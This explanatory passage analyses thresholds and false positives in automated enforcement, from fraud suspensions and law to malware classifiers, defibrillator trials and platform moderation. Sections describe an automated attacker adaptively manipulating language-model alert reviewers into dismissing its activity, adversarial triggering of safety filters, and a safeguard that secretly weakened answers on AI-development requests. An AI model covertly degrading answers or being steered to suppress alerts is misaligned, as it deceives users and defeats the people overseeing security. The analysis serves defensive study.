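The share of appeals that succeed is no better as a measure, because the people who appeal are not a random sample and some of them are guilty. Suppose that, at setting B, 20% of the 999 wrongly suspended customers appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, while 30% of the 700 fraudsters appeal and 10% of those appeals succeed. The company receives about 410 appeals and grants about 201, including 21 from fraudsters.

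| | 20% of honest customers appeal | 5% of honest customers appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of suspensions | 12% | 4% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 49% | 25% |
| True share of suspensions that are wrongful | 59% | 59% |

The second column shows what happens if the company makes its appeal form harder to find but determined fraudsters keep using it. Both appeal figures improve greatly, although the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

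A successful appeal may not mean that the original decision was unreasonable. The Michigan agency points out that hearings often bring up facts it never had. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of the appeals they decided, and that figure includes both errors of judgement and decisions changed because of late evidence. Appeals can show what kinds of mistakes a system makes, but an operator has to check cases that nobody complained about to find out how many it makes, as Michigan eventually did.

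### What the law requires

Several laws make operators pay more of the cost of their mistakes, mostly by requiring a person to be available afterwards.

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A decision to stop someone's unemployment benefit clearly qualifies, but sending one email to the spam folder probably does not. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on either of those exceptions must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

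The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, was more cautious. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's structural changes to the article. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it added that a company using the contract exception may automate a decision even if a human could also make it, and that the company should use the least intrusive automated method when several work equally well.

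None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that position in February. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

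Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms may remove content or suspend accounts automatically, but they must give reasons and offer a free internal complaint procedure for at least six months. Suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be fully automated. Users can also go to an outside dispute body, and the platform generally pays the fees. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

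Britain now allows more automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and keeps the general restriction only for significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Companies can automate most other significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The law thus relies more on correcting mistakes than on preventing them. After MiDAS, Michigan instead banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer has identified.

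How far a right to human review moves an operator's threshold depends on what reviews cost the operator. The payment company that reimburses fraud bears 20 of the loss from each wrongful suspension. Suppose a review costs it 30 and half of all suspended customers, honest or not, ask for one. Reviews then add an average of 15 to the company's cost for every suspension, which raises its own threshold only from 2% to 3.4%. If reviews also reduce the honest customer's loss from 180 to 60, the right threshold, counting everyone's losses, falls from 17% to about 9%. Most of the improvement comes from corrected mistakes, and the company still suspends too readily. Making it compensate customers in full would raise its threshold to the right level.

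The same rules make the marketplace's problem worse. Its threshold for suspension was already too high because buyers bore the fraud losses, and an expensive complaint procedure gives it another reason not to suspend anyone. It needs to bear more of the harm from the fraud it misses. The Digital Services Act partly does this too, because a host that knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly can lose its protection from liability.

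### Comparing systems without agreeing on the cost

Honest customers, fraud victims and the company may never agree on *C*, but they may still be able to agree on which system to use. *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, introduced a method for making this kind of choice. They developed it for doctors choosing between prediction models when patients differ in how much they fear unnecessary treatment.

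The method scores each system by its net benefit:

net benefit = (correct actions ÷ cases) − (wrongful actions ÷ cases) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the probability of harm at which a person would want the system to act. For a fully effective action, *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) is again *C*/*H*, so if that person would act at 10%, each wrongful action subtracts a ninth of what a correct one adds. Vickers and Elkin calculate the net benefit at every plausible threshold and plot it as a curve, alongside the curves for treating everybody and treating nobody. They demonstrate the method on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. If one model's curve is highest at every threshold that reasonable people hold, that model is the best choice for all of them.

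Suppose a supplier offers the payment company a new classifier that catches 60% of fraud with a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Each month it would correctly suspend 600 accounts and wrongly suspend about 200. The table shows net benefit multiplied by the million accounts, so each unit is worth one fraud caught with no honest customer suspended. *H* is 1,000.

| Cost of a wrongful suspension | Threshold | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | New classifier |
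|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 800 | 690 | 499 | 598 |
| 40 | 4% | 500 | 660 | 496 | 592 |
| 160 | 14% | −698 | 540 | 484 | 568 |
| 400 | 29% | −3,096 | 300 | 460 | 520 |
| 900 | 47% | −8,091 | −199 | 410 | 420 |
| 2,000 | 67% | −19,080 | −1,298 | 300 | 200 |

The new classifier is the best choice if the cost of a wrongful suspension, *C*, is between about 125 and 1,000. A consumer group that puts *C* at 900 and a company that puts it at 160 would both choose it, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than five. Without it, the company would prefer setting B and the consumer group setting C. Someone who puts *C* at 40 or 2,000 would still disagree with them about which to choose.

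The table applies only if suspension prevents all of the harm. If it prevents half, each wrongful suspension counts twice as much relative to a fraud caught, so someone who puts *C* at 450 should use the row for 900. The curves also depend on how common fraud is in the data, so the company should redraw them if fraud becomes much more common.

The method also depends on an accurate count of wrongful actions. If the company treated the 201 successful appeals at setting B as its only mistakes, it would count the other 1,498 suspensions as frauds caught. With *C* at 200, the net benefit would then appear to be about 1,458 instead of 500, which is more than a perfect system could achieve with only 1,000 fraudulent accounts.

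## Why do systems make more mistakes in use than in testing?

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows *p*, the probability that a case is harmful. In practice, the operator has only a score. The score may differ from *p* at launch, and the gap can grow as customers and fraudsters change. Some people will also try to mislead the classifier. Testing before launch can miss all of these problems.

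### Scores that are too high

Suppose the payment company treats its classifier's scores as probabilities and suspends every account scoring above 1/6, the right threshold when *C* is 200 and *H* is 1,000. It then investigates a month's suspensions to find out how many of the accounts were fraudulent.

| Score | Accounts | Fraudulent | Actual share | Net gain from suspending them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
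| About 0.9 | 600 | 450 | 75% | 420,000 |
| About 0.6 | 500 | 125 | 25% | 50,000 |
| About 0.3 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | −280,000 |

Suspending all three groups gains 190,000 compared with having no system. Suspending only the first two would gain 470,000. Only 5% of the accounts that score 0.3 are fraudulent, far below the 17% that the formula requires, although the score itself seems easily high enough to justify suspension.

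Recalibration replaces each score with the frequency of harm found at that score, so 0.3 becomes 0.05. The company needs labelled accounts that were not used in training. It should pick them at random within each range of scores, because a random sample of 1,000 accounts from the whole population would contain only about one fraudster. Averages for each range can be unreliable when the groups are small, so statisticians usually fit a curve. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls, which is more flexible but needs more data. Neither method puts a lower-scoring account above a higher-scoring one, so recalibration cannot help a classifier that ranks accounts badly.

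If only the base rate has changed, the company can correct the probabilities without new labels. It converts them to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and uses

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

If fraud rises from 1 account in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the probability that an account in the third group is fraudulent rises from 5% to about 35%, and suspending those accounts becomes worthwhile. This assumes that the new fraudsters look like the old ones.

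AI models that state their own confidence need the same treatment. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models review security alerts in a simulated company. A model could dismiss an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The small models Canale had fine-tuned for the job stated 0.9 every time, because every training example contained that number, so the condition never stopped them. Two Google models also did poorly, with Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text and calibrating it on separate alerts, but did not test this.

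### Files from an unfamiliar build tool

Recalibration works only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. Canale's tests on real malware show that a classifier can fail badly when the new cases differ.

Canale used 184,103 Windows program files, some malicious and some harmless. When the harmless test files came from familiar build tools, the software that turns source code into a finished program, a classifier called MalConv, which reads a file's raw bytes, detected 99.92% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Canale had also kept back 3,634 harmless files made with a different family of tools, and MalConv gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. A second classifier, which used structural features of the files, still detected 99.2% of malware when these unfamiliar files were the harmless files in the test.

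Moving the threshold would not have fixed MalConv, because any threshold high enough to keep false positives on the unfamiliar files to 1% or less would have stopped it from detecting any malware. Suppose a company's new programs all come from the unfamiliar tools and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. If a system deleted every program that scored above 0.999, at most about 1 in 180 deletions would be correct, even though scores that high should mean that it is hardly ever wrong.

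MalConv failed in use because it had learned to recognise build tools as well as malware. This shortcut worked in testing because the harmless test files came from the same tools as the harmless training files. MalConv reads only the first two megabytes of a file, but a version that reads whole files failed in the same way.

Structural features can be shortcuts too. In Canale's Mac data, 65% of the malware used for training came as "universal" files, which run on two kinds of processor, and none of the harmless programs did. In validation, a model that looked only at file headers ranked a malicious file above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware was universal, and the model ranked the malicious file higher just 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

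Operators can test for this kind of failure by leaving a whole group out of training and testing on it, such as all files from one build tool or all customers in one country, instead of testing on a random sample of cases. A random split puts files from every build tool in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on the tool passes the test easily.

### Thresholds that drift

The files a classifier sees can also change gradually after training. Canale trained a structural classifier on three months of malware data, chose a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and tested it on later months. A malicious file still scored above a harmless one at least 99.86% of the time, but the false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Retraining every month kept the rate between 0.03% and 0.19%, apart from one month at 0.34%.

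The same drift would eliminate the benefit of the payment company's setting B, which has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the rate rose to 0.35%, total losses would be about the same as with no system. At 0.62%, they would be about 1.54 million a month, compared with 1 million with no system. An operator who checked only how well the classifier ranks cases would not detect the problem.

Canale therefore recommends monitoring how often scores cross the threshold, which requires no labeling. At setting B, the company normally suspends about 1,700 accounts a month, and at a false-positive rate of 0.62% it would suspend about 6,900. A wave of real fraud could cause a similar jump, so someone still has to check a sample of the suspensions.

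Missed harm is harder to notice because it produces no alerts. In Canale's simulation, the complete detection system found 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but 17% of attacks of other types. The attacks were artificial, so the gap may be a different size on real networks, but a detection rate measured on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how well a system will detect new ones.

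### How many test cases show that errors are rare?

By the same calculation that gave the number of harmless cases a strict cap requires, a test without mistakes only sets an upper limit on a classifier's false-positive rate. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent harmless cases, the operator can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but can't claim a lower limit with the same confidence. A classifier with a rate of 1 in 50,000 would also pass that test without a mistake 55% of the time.

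By the same calculation, if a classifier makes no errors on *n* harmless cases, its false-positive rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harmless cases if the classifier makes no errors, 47,000 if it makes one, and 78,000 if it makes three. Microsoft's 99% precision target, applied to the payment company, required a false-positive rate of about 1 in 200,000. Confirming that would take about 600,000 harmless accounts with no errors.

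Real test sets often provide less evidence than their size suggests. For example, 30,000 messages from 300 people are not 30,000 independent cases. Canale found that 69 test files for an uncommon type of processor were almost identical builds of one malicious program, and treated them as effectively one sample. Wrong labels also distort results. If 1 in 1,000 of the accounts labelled harmless in a test is really fraudulent, 30,000 such accounts include 30 fraudulent ones. A good classifier would flag most of these, and the test would wrongly count them as false positives. If the classifier's true false-positive rate were 1 in 10,000, only about three of the recorded false positives would be real mistakes.

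It takes less work to run the classifier on live accounts without letting it act, and have people check every account it would have suspended. At setting C, they would check about 600 accounts a month instead of a million. They would find about 100 honest customers, and dividing that by the total of 999,000 honest customers gives the false-positive rate. The other accounts don't need checking because only flagged accounts can be false positives. This method also tests the classifier on the company's current customers rather than on old cases. But fraudsters go unpunished during the trial, and the company doesn't learn how they would react to suspensions.

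### Many checks on the same person

False-positive rates usually describe a single check, but many systems check the same person again and again. If each check has probability *f* of wrongly hitting a harmless person and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful action in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At 0.01% per check, 1,000 checks a year wrongly hit about 9.5% of harmless users.

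| False-positive rate per check | 12 checks a year | 365 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 31% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Checks are rarely independent, since a classifier tends to flag the same people again, as with repeated holds on payments. This does not change the average number of wrongful actions, but it concentrates them on fewer people. If 0.01% of checks lead to wrongful action and each user is checked 1,000 times a year, there is one wrongful action a year for every ten users. If all of them fall on the same 1% of users, each of those people suffers about ten a year. Such a system may look acceptable because it affects few users, yet be unusable for people in a particular profession.

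AI filters make an unusually large number of checks. Anthropic says the classifiers on its Opus 5 models check everything the model reads, including the user's messages, files, web search results and stored memory. A request that stays in the conversation can also trigger the classifiers again after the user switches back to the stronger model.

Repeated checks catch more harmful cases, so checking less often is not always better. An operator who sets a target per check should first decide what share of harmless people it is willing to act against wrongly in a year. If each person gets 1,000 independent checks a year, keeping that share at 1% requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 per check. By the earlier rule, confirming that rate requires about 300,000 harmless test cases with no false positives.

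### One fault, thousands of bans

The cost formulas treat each mistake separately, but a software fault can cause thousands at once. The chat service Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts in 2026 for harmless images. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that the images included chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user said a Minecraft screenshot got his account permanently suspended for child sexual abuse material.

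Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material and expects some false matches. According to the company's explanation in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, a match should only pause the user's uploads until staff have checked the image. A bug instead banned the account and kept the ban in place even after staff had cleared the user. Discord said the bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, plus about 200 more in one weekend, and that it had reinstated them all.

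This could happen even if the classifier was as accurate as before. Discord could accept false matches because it expected each one to lead to only a short pause and a person to correct any mistakes. The bug changed the action and stopped the corrections from taking effect. In the correction formula, it greatly increased *C* and reduced the chance of a correction to almost zero, but the threshold did not change.

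A cap on actions per hour limits the damage from a sudden fault. The payment company screens about 1,400 accounts an hour and at setting B suspends two or three of them. Suppose a bad update makes it suspend 18% of accounts, and staff take 12 hours to notice. Without a cap, it would suspend about 3,000 customers, almost all of them honest, at a cost of about 600,000. With a cap of 10 an hour, it would suspend 120, at a cost of about 24,000. The system would also reach the cap within minutes, which could alert staff much sooner. The saving is probably larger than these figures suggest, because 3,000 appeals at once would overwhelm staff who normally answer in two days.

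An hourly cap might not have helped Discord much, because its bans were spread over weeks at roughly five to ten an hour. On the weekend that drew attention to the fault, there were only about four an hour. A large service would probably have set its cap above these rates. Counting the accounts that staff had cleared but that remained banned would have been a better safeguard. That count should always be zero, so even one such account would have revealed the fault.

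Caps also limit the response to real attacks. If criminals hijack 500 accounts in an hour, a cap of 10 suspensions leaves 490 active. The company could switch to a milder action above the cap, such as holding payments, while someone investigates. Acting on the highest scores first is not a safe way to ration suspensions, because in Canale's malware test many of the highest scores belonged to harmless files.

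### Triggering the system against someone else

People can also cause wrongful actions deliberately. For example, some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. This keeps out thieves, but it also lets anyone who knows the username lock out the owner.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that adversarial prompts or tampered training data can make a language model's safety filters block legitimate requests. Such attacks deny service to other people but don't help anyone produce dangerous content. The paper recommended that developers test their filters for false positives as well as for missed harm. The experiments ran on local computers with public datasets, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often anyone uses it.

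AI filters now check material from more sources, which could give outsiders more opportunities to trigger them. Anthropic's classifiers read files and search results, so text that the user did not write can trigger a fallback, in which a substitute model answers instead. A fallback does little harm, but applications that other companies build on Anthropic's models have one only if their developers set it up. Without one, a triggered classifier stops the answer. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for those developers, also warns that a fallback turns into a refusal if the substitute model is overloaded.

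People who deliberately trigger the classifier can change which threshold is best. The payment company's setting B was only 20,180 a month cheaper than setting C. If a malicious competitor can get just over 100 honest shops suspended each month at setting B but none at setting C, C becomes the better choice. Another remedy is to act against whatever caused the alert, for example by blocking a suspicious file instead of suspending the person who received it.

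### Learning from the system's responses

An attacker who sees that the system blocked an attempt can change it and try again. A detection rate measured on single attempts therefore overstates the protection. If the system catches 70% of attempts and each retry has an independent 30% chance of success, 51% of attackers get through within two attempts and 97% within ten.

Retries are not really independent, and how much they help an attacker varies. Canale let an automated attacker try to persuade language models to dismiss alerts about its activity. The attacker saw only the verdict on each attempt and could adapt. Against a small Google model, it succeeded in 22% of cases on the first attempt and in 56% within eight attempts. Against Google's stronger Gemini 4, it succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure. There were fewer than 30 cases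 for each model, so the percentages are rough.

An operator can make probing harder by limiting attempts, giving vague reasons for a block or suspending people who keep trying. But an honest user who has been wrongly blocked needs to know what happened in order to correct the mistake, and the same information helps attackers get around the filter. Anthropic faced this conflict when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

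### Visible and hidden safeguards

Fable 5's fallback for cybersecurity and biology was visible from the start, but for requests about developing advanced AI models, the model limited the quality of its answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

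Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, but the restriction itself stayed, so critics got only part of what they wanted (Fortune, 2026). The company's explanation appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which had let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

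The argument is reasonable but limited. If people can see that a request was blocked, they can reword it until it passes, so the filter has to cover variations of a dangerous request and will catch some harmless ones that resemble them. If they can't tell that the filter acted, they have less to guide their rewording, and a filter that blocks a narrower range of requests may be enough.

But hiding the action makes each mistake worse. A user who doesn't know that the system weakened an answer cannot appeal or ask another model, and may build on the answer for weeks. Suppose that in every 100,000 requests, a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 10 answers, doing 50 units of harm each time, while a visible one wrongly blocks 100 requests, doing 2 units each time. The hidden safeguard does 500 units of harm and the visible one 200, even though the visible one has ten times as many false positives.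 The hidden one would do less harm only if each of its mistakes did less than 20 units.

The example leaves out two disadvantages. Users cannot report mistakes they don't notice, so the operator is less likely to learn how many it makes. Once people know that a safeguard secretly makes some answers worse, they also have reason to suspect it whenever they get a poor answer, even if it played no part. Only 0.03% of traffic was at risk, but anyone working on AI could reasonably wonder whether their own requests were affected.

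Anthropic's statement gives no false-positive rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy Anthropic gave up. The loss may have been temporary, since by September 2026 Anthropic counted AI development among the categories in which its classifiers produced the fewest false positives. By then, however, it could see that users were being blocked and could adjust the classifiers.

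### Charging for blocked requests

An operator can make probing its filter more expensive instead of hiding its responses. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers paid nothing for requests blocked before any output, and those requests did not count towards their usage limits, so anyone could test the filter almost for free. Anthropic now counts every blocked request towards those limits and charges the normal price for early blocks in three categories: biology, AI development and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. It says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards.

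A charge for blocked requests falls most heavily on people who trigger the filter often. At 5 cents per blocked request, someone who needs 10,000 blocked attempts to map the filter would pay $500, while a biologist wrongly blocked five times a year would pay 25 cents. The charge does little to stop someone who needs only 20 attempts, or a government that can afford millions of them. The usage limits may do more to hinder well-funded attackers, because they slow probing on each account regardless of how much the attacker can pay.

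The charge also adds to *C*. A user with fallback switched on pays for both the blocked request and the substitute model's answer. Charging is therefore easiest to justify where wrongful blocks are rare, and Anthropic says it chose the three categories because it measures few false positives in them. It doesn't charge for early blocks in cybersecurity, where legitimate work can look much like an attack.

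Charging customers for wrongful blocks also creates a bad incentive, because the operator earns money from its own mistakes. The sums are tiny compared with what Michigan's unemployment agency earned from its penalties, and wrongly blocked customers may leave. Refunding wrongful blocks would remove the incentive, but the operator would first have to identify them.

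## What happened when working systems changed their thresholds?

The losses at settings A, B and C in the fraud example are invented. Real operators often change their thresholds but rarely publish how both kinds of error changed. The best evidence comes from implanted defibrillators, because doctors assigned the devices' thresholds at random and counted the deaths. YouTube and Meta have published figures from before and after they changed how readily they remove content, but neither company had a comparison group.

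### Defibrillators with higher thresholds

An implanted defibrillator acts when the heart beats faster than a programmed rate for longer than a programmed time. It follows fixed rules, so a trial that compares settings tests only the threshold. Doctors used to set both numbers low. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, this caused more inappropriate shocks, but doctors thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death.

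MADIT-RIT, a trial whose results Arthur Moss presented in November 2012, tested that belief. It enrolled 1,500 patients who were at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but had not yet had one. Doctors randomly assigned them to three groups and followed them for 1.4 years on average. In the table, "treatment" means a shock or a burst of pacing pulses.

| Group | When the device treats | Patients treated inappropriately | Patients treated appropriately | Died |
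|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (514 patients) | From 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds, from 200 after 1 second | 20% | 22% | 6.6% |
| High rate (500) | From 200 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds | 4% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delayed (486) | From 170 beats a minute after 60 seconds, from 200 after 12 seconds, from 250 after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 6% | 4.3% |

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the higher threshold used in the high-rate group cut the risk of inappropriate treatment by 79% (hazard ratio 0.21) and the risk of death by 55% (hazard ratio 0.45). Most of the inappropriate treatments it avoided were pacing rather than shocks.

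The column for appropriate treatment shows that devices in the high-rate group treated fewer than half as many patients for the genuine arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms) they exist to stop. Anyone who judged the settings by detection rate would have rejected the new one. Surprisingly, though, fewer patients died, and fainting was about as common in all three groups. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests, based on these results, that many slower arrhythmias end by themselves. If so, *H* was much lower for those arrhythmias than doctors had assumed, and many correct treatments prevented no harm.

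The trial is also relevant to *C* and to the harm that treatment can do even when the arrhythmia is real. Earlier researchers worried mostly about shocks, but the American College of Cardiology suggests that pacing may do harm too. A higher *C*, more harm from treating real arrhythmias and a lower *H* all raise the best threshold, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It compares whole settings and shows which did better overall.

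The size of the improvement is uncertain because only 71 patients died: 34 in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. The high-rate setting could plausibly have reduced deaths by anywhere from 15% to 76%, and chance could explain the difference for the delayed group. The American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating". Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial, but a death is hard to misclassify, so the main outcome is more trustworthy than an operator's count of its own mistakes.

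The delayed group illustrates waiting for evidence. A rhythm that stops by itself within a minute needed no treatment, but a device that acts after 2.5 seconds cannot detect this. The trial allowed 60 seconds for the slowest arrhythmias but only 2.5 for the fastest, which can kill sooner. This fits the formula for waiting, because *d*, the share of the harm that happens during the wait, is larger for a faster rhythm. The result does not conflict with the finding that first shocks work less well after long delays, because that study measured delays of minutes in people whose hearts had already stopped.

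A later randomised trial, ADVANCE III, changed only the duration. Devices in one group acted when 18 of the last 24 heartbeats were too fast, and those in the other group waited for 30 of 40. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that patients with the longer setting had fewer inappropriate shocks and no higher risk of fainting. The difference in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that higher thresholds reduce wrongful treatment is therefore stronger than the evidence that they save lives.

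Some doctors have set the threshold even higher. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of patients a year received inappropriate treatment. Some 1.9% had symptoms from an untreated arrhythmia between 170 and 220, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show whether 220 is better than 200.

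Practice changed too. In 2015 an international group of heart-rhythm societies recommended that devices in patients like those in MADIT-RIT start treating at 185 to 200 beats a minute, after 6 to 12 seconds or 30 heartbeats. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* reports that the settings recommended in Japan after MADIT-RIT were a 60-second delay or monitoring alone for rhythms from 170 beats a minute, with shocks starting between 200 and 250. But many more people were living with older devices than received new ones each year, and the older devices kept the thresholds doctors had set before the trials unless someone reprogrammed them.

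### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube moved in the opposite direction in March 2020, when the pandemic sent its reviewers home. Normally, its software flagged videos and people decided which ones to remove. YouTube says in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. With few reviewers available, it chose to let the software remove many videos by itself rather than remove only those that reviewers had time to check. It knew that some harmless videos would also be removed.

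| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | about 2.7% | about 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The appeal counts come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Software was first to flag 10.85 million of the 11.4 million videos, according to Screen Rant, though people reviewed some of those before removal.

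The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of the error rate, as Michigan's fraud cases showed. A change in that share is a little more informative. Reinstated videos rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. If uploaders of harmless videos were as likely to appeal and to win as before, the wrongful share of removals roughly doubled, and the number of wrongful removals roughly quadrupled because total removals also nearly doubled.

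Even so, most of the extra removals may have been correct. If 10% of removals were wrongful before the change and 20% after it, about 1.7 million of the 5.3 million extra removals would have been wrongful and 3.6 million correct. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on *C* and *H*, which YouTube did not estimate.

YouTube acted as if *H* differed between subjects. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for child safety and violent extremism, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently. Child safety became the most common reason for removal, at 33.5% of the total according to MyJoyOnline. Under the cost formula, more severe harm justifies a lower threshold, but only if the harm is real, and a video of a silly dare is unlikely to do as much damage as a recruitment film.

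YouTube also made each mistake less harmful. A video removed without human review usually brought no strike, the penalty that can eventually close a channel, unless the company was very confident that the video broke its rules. YouTube also assigned more staff to appeals. Both measures reduce *C*, so they partly justify the lower threshold. They also make the two quarters harder to compare, since people who receive no strike have less reason to appeal. The wrongful share may therefore have more than doubled.

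The only useful figure on effectiveness comes from Screen Rant, which reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views when they were removed. Removing a harmful video before anyone sees it prevents nearly all of the harm it would have done on YouTube. But many of the videos would have attracted few viewers anyway, and without the same figure for videos that people reviewed before removal, it is unclear how much extra harm the software prevented by acting faster.

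YouTube took all the measurements itself, without a randomised comparison. People's viewing and uploading habits also changed during lockdown, so some of the extra removals may have come from a rise in harmful uploads. YouTube reported how much it removed but not how much harmful material viewers still saw, so we cannot tell from the removal count whether residual harm fell.

Later that year YouTube brought human moderators back. YouGov, citing the Financial Times, reports that the software had been "over-zealous" and that Neal Mohan, then chief product officer, said computers lack a human understanding of context. The company evidently preferred human review once it could staff it again, but this does not show that letting the software act alone was the wrong choice while the reviewers were away.

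### Meta asks for more confidence

In January 2025 Meta decided that its systems were removing too much from Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many mistakes, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports before acting. In December 2024 it had been removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks.

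Meta's enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025. They were down by more than 75% by August, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide precision figures, which were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by mid-2026.

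Precision improved much less than the fall in mistakes might suggest. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes less will inevitably make fewer mistakes. If Meta removed 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, a 75% fall in mistakes would leave about 38. If those 38 made up 10% of all removals, total removals would have fallen to about 375, and correct removals from 850 to about 340. This example is only an illustration because it combines American and worldwide figures. But Meta does report that it acted on less content in a range of policy areas, and that it acted on a smaller share of that content before a user complained.

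Unlike YouTube in 2020, Meta also published a measure of what it missed, called prevalence. This is the estimated share of all views that went to rule-breaking content, so 0.07% means 7 in every 10,000 views. It comes closer to measuring residual harm than a detection rate does, because it counts what people saw, including posts that Meta removed later. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, while most other categories hardly changed.

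| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | increased again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
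| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The increase in early 2025 was small in absolute terms, but it meant that people saw roughly 40% more of this material. The increase that spring is the clearest evidence of a trade-off, because Meta itself attributed it to the effort to reduce mistakes and then took steps to limit it. The later figures are much harder to compare with the earlier ones. Meta said the jump in summer 2025 came largely from how people labelled the samples. It added in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI to help measure prevalence in future reports.

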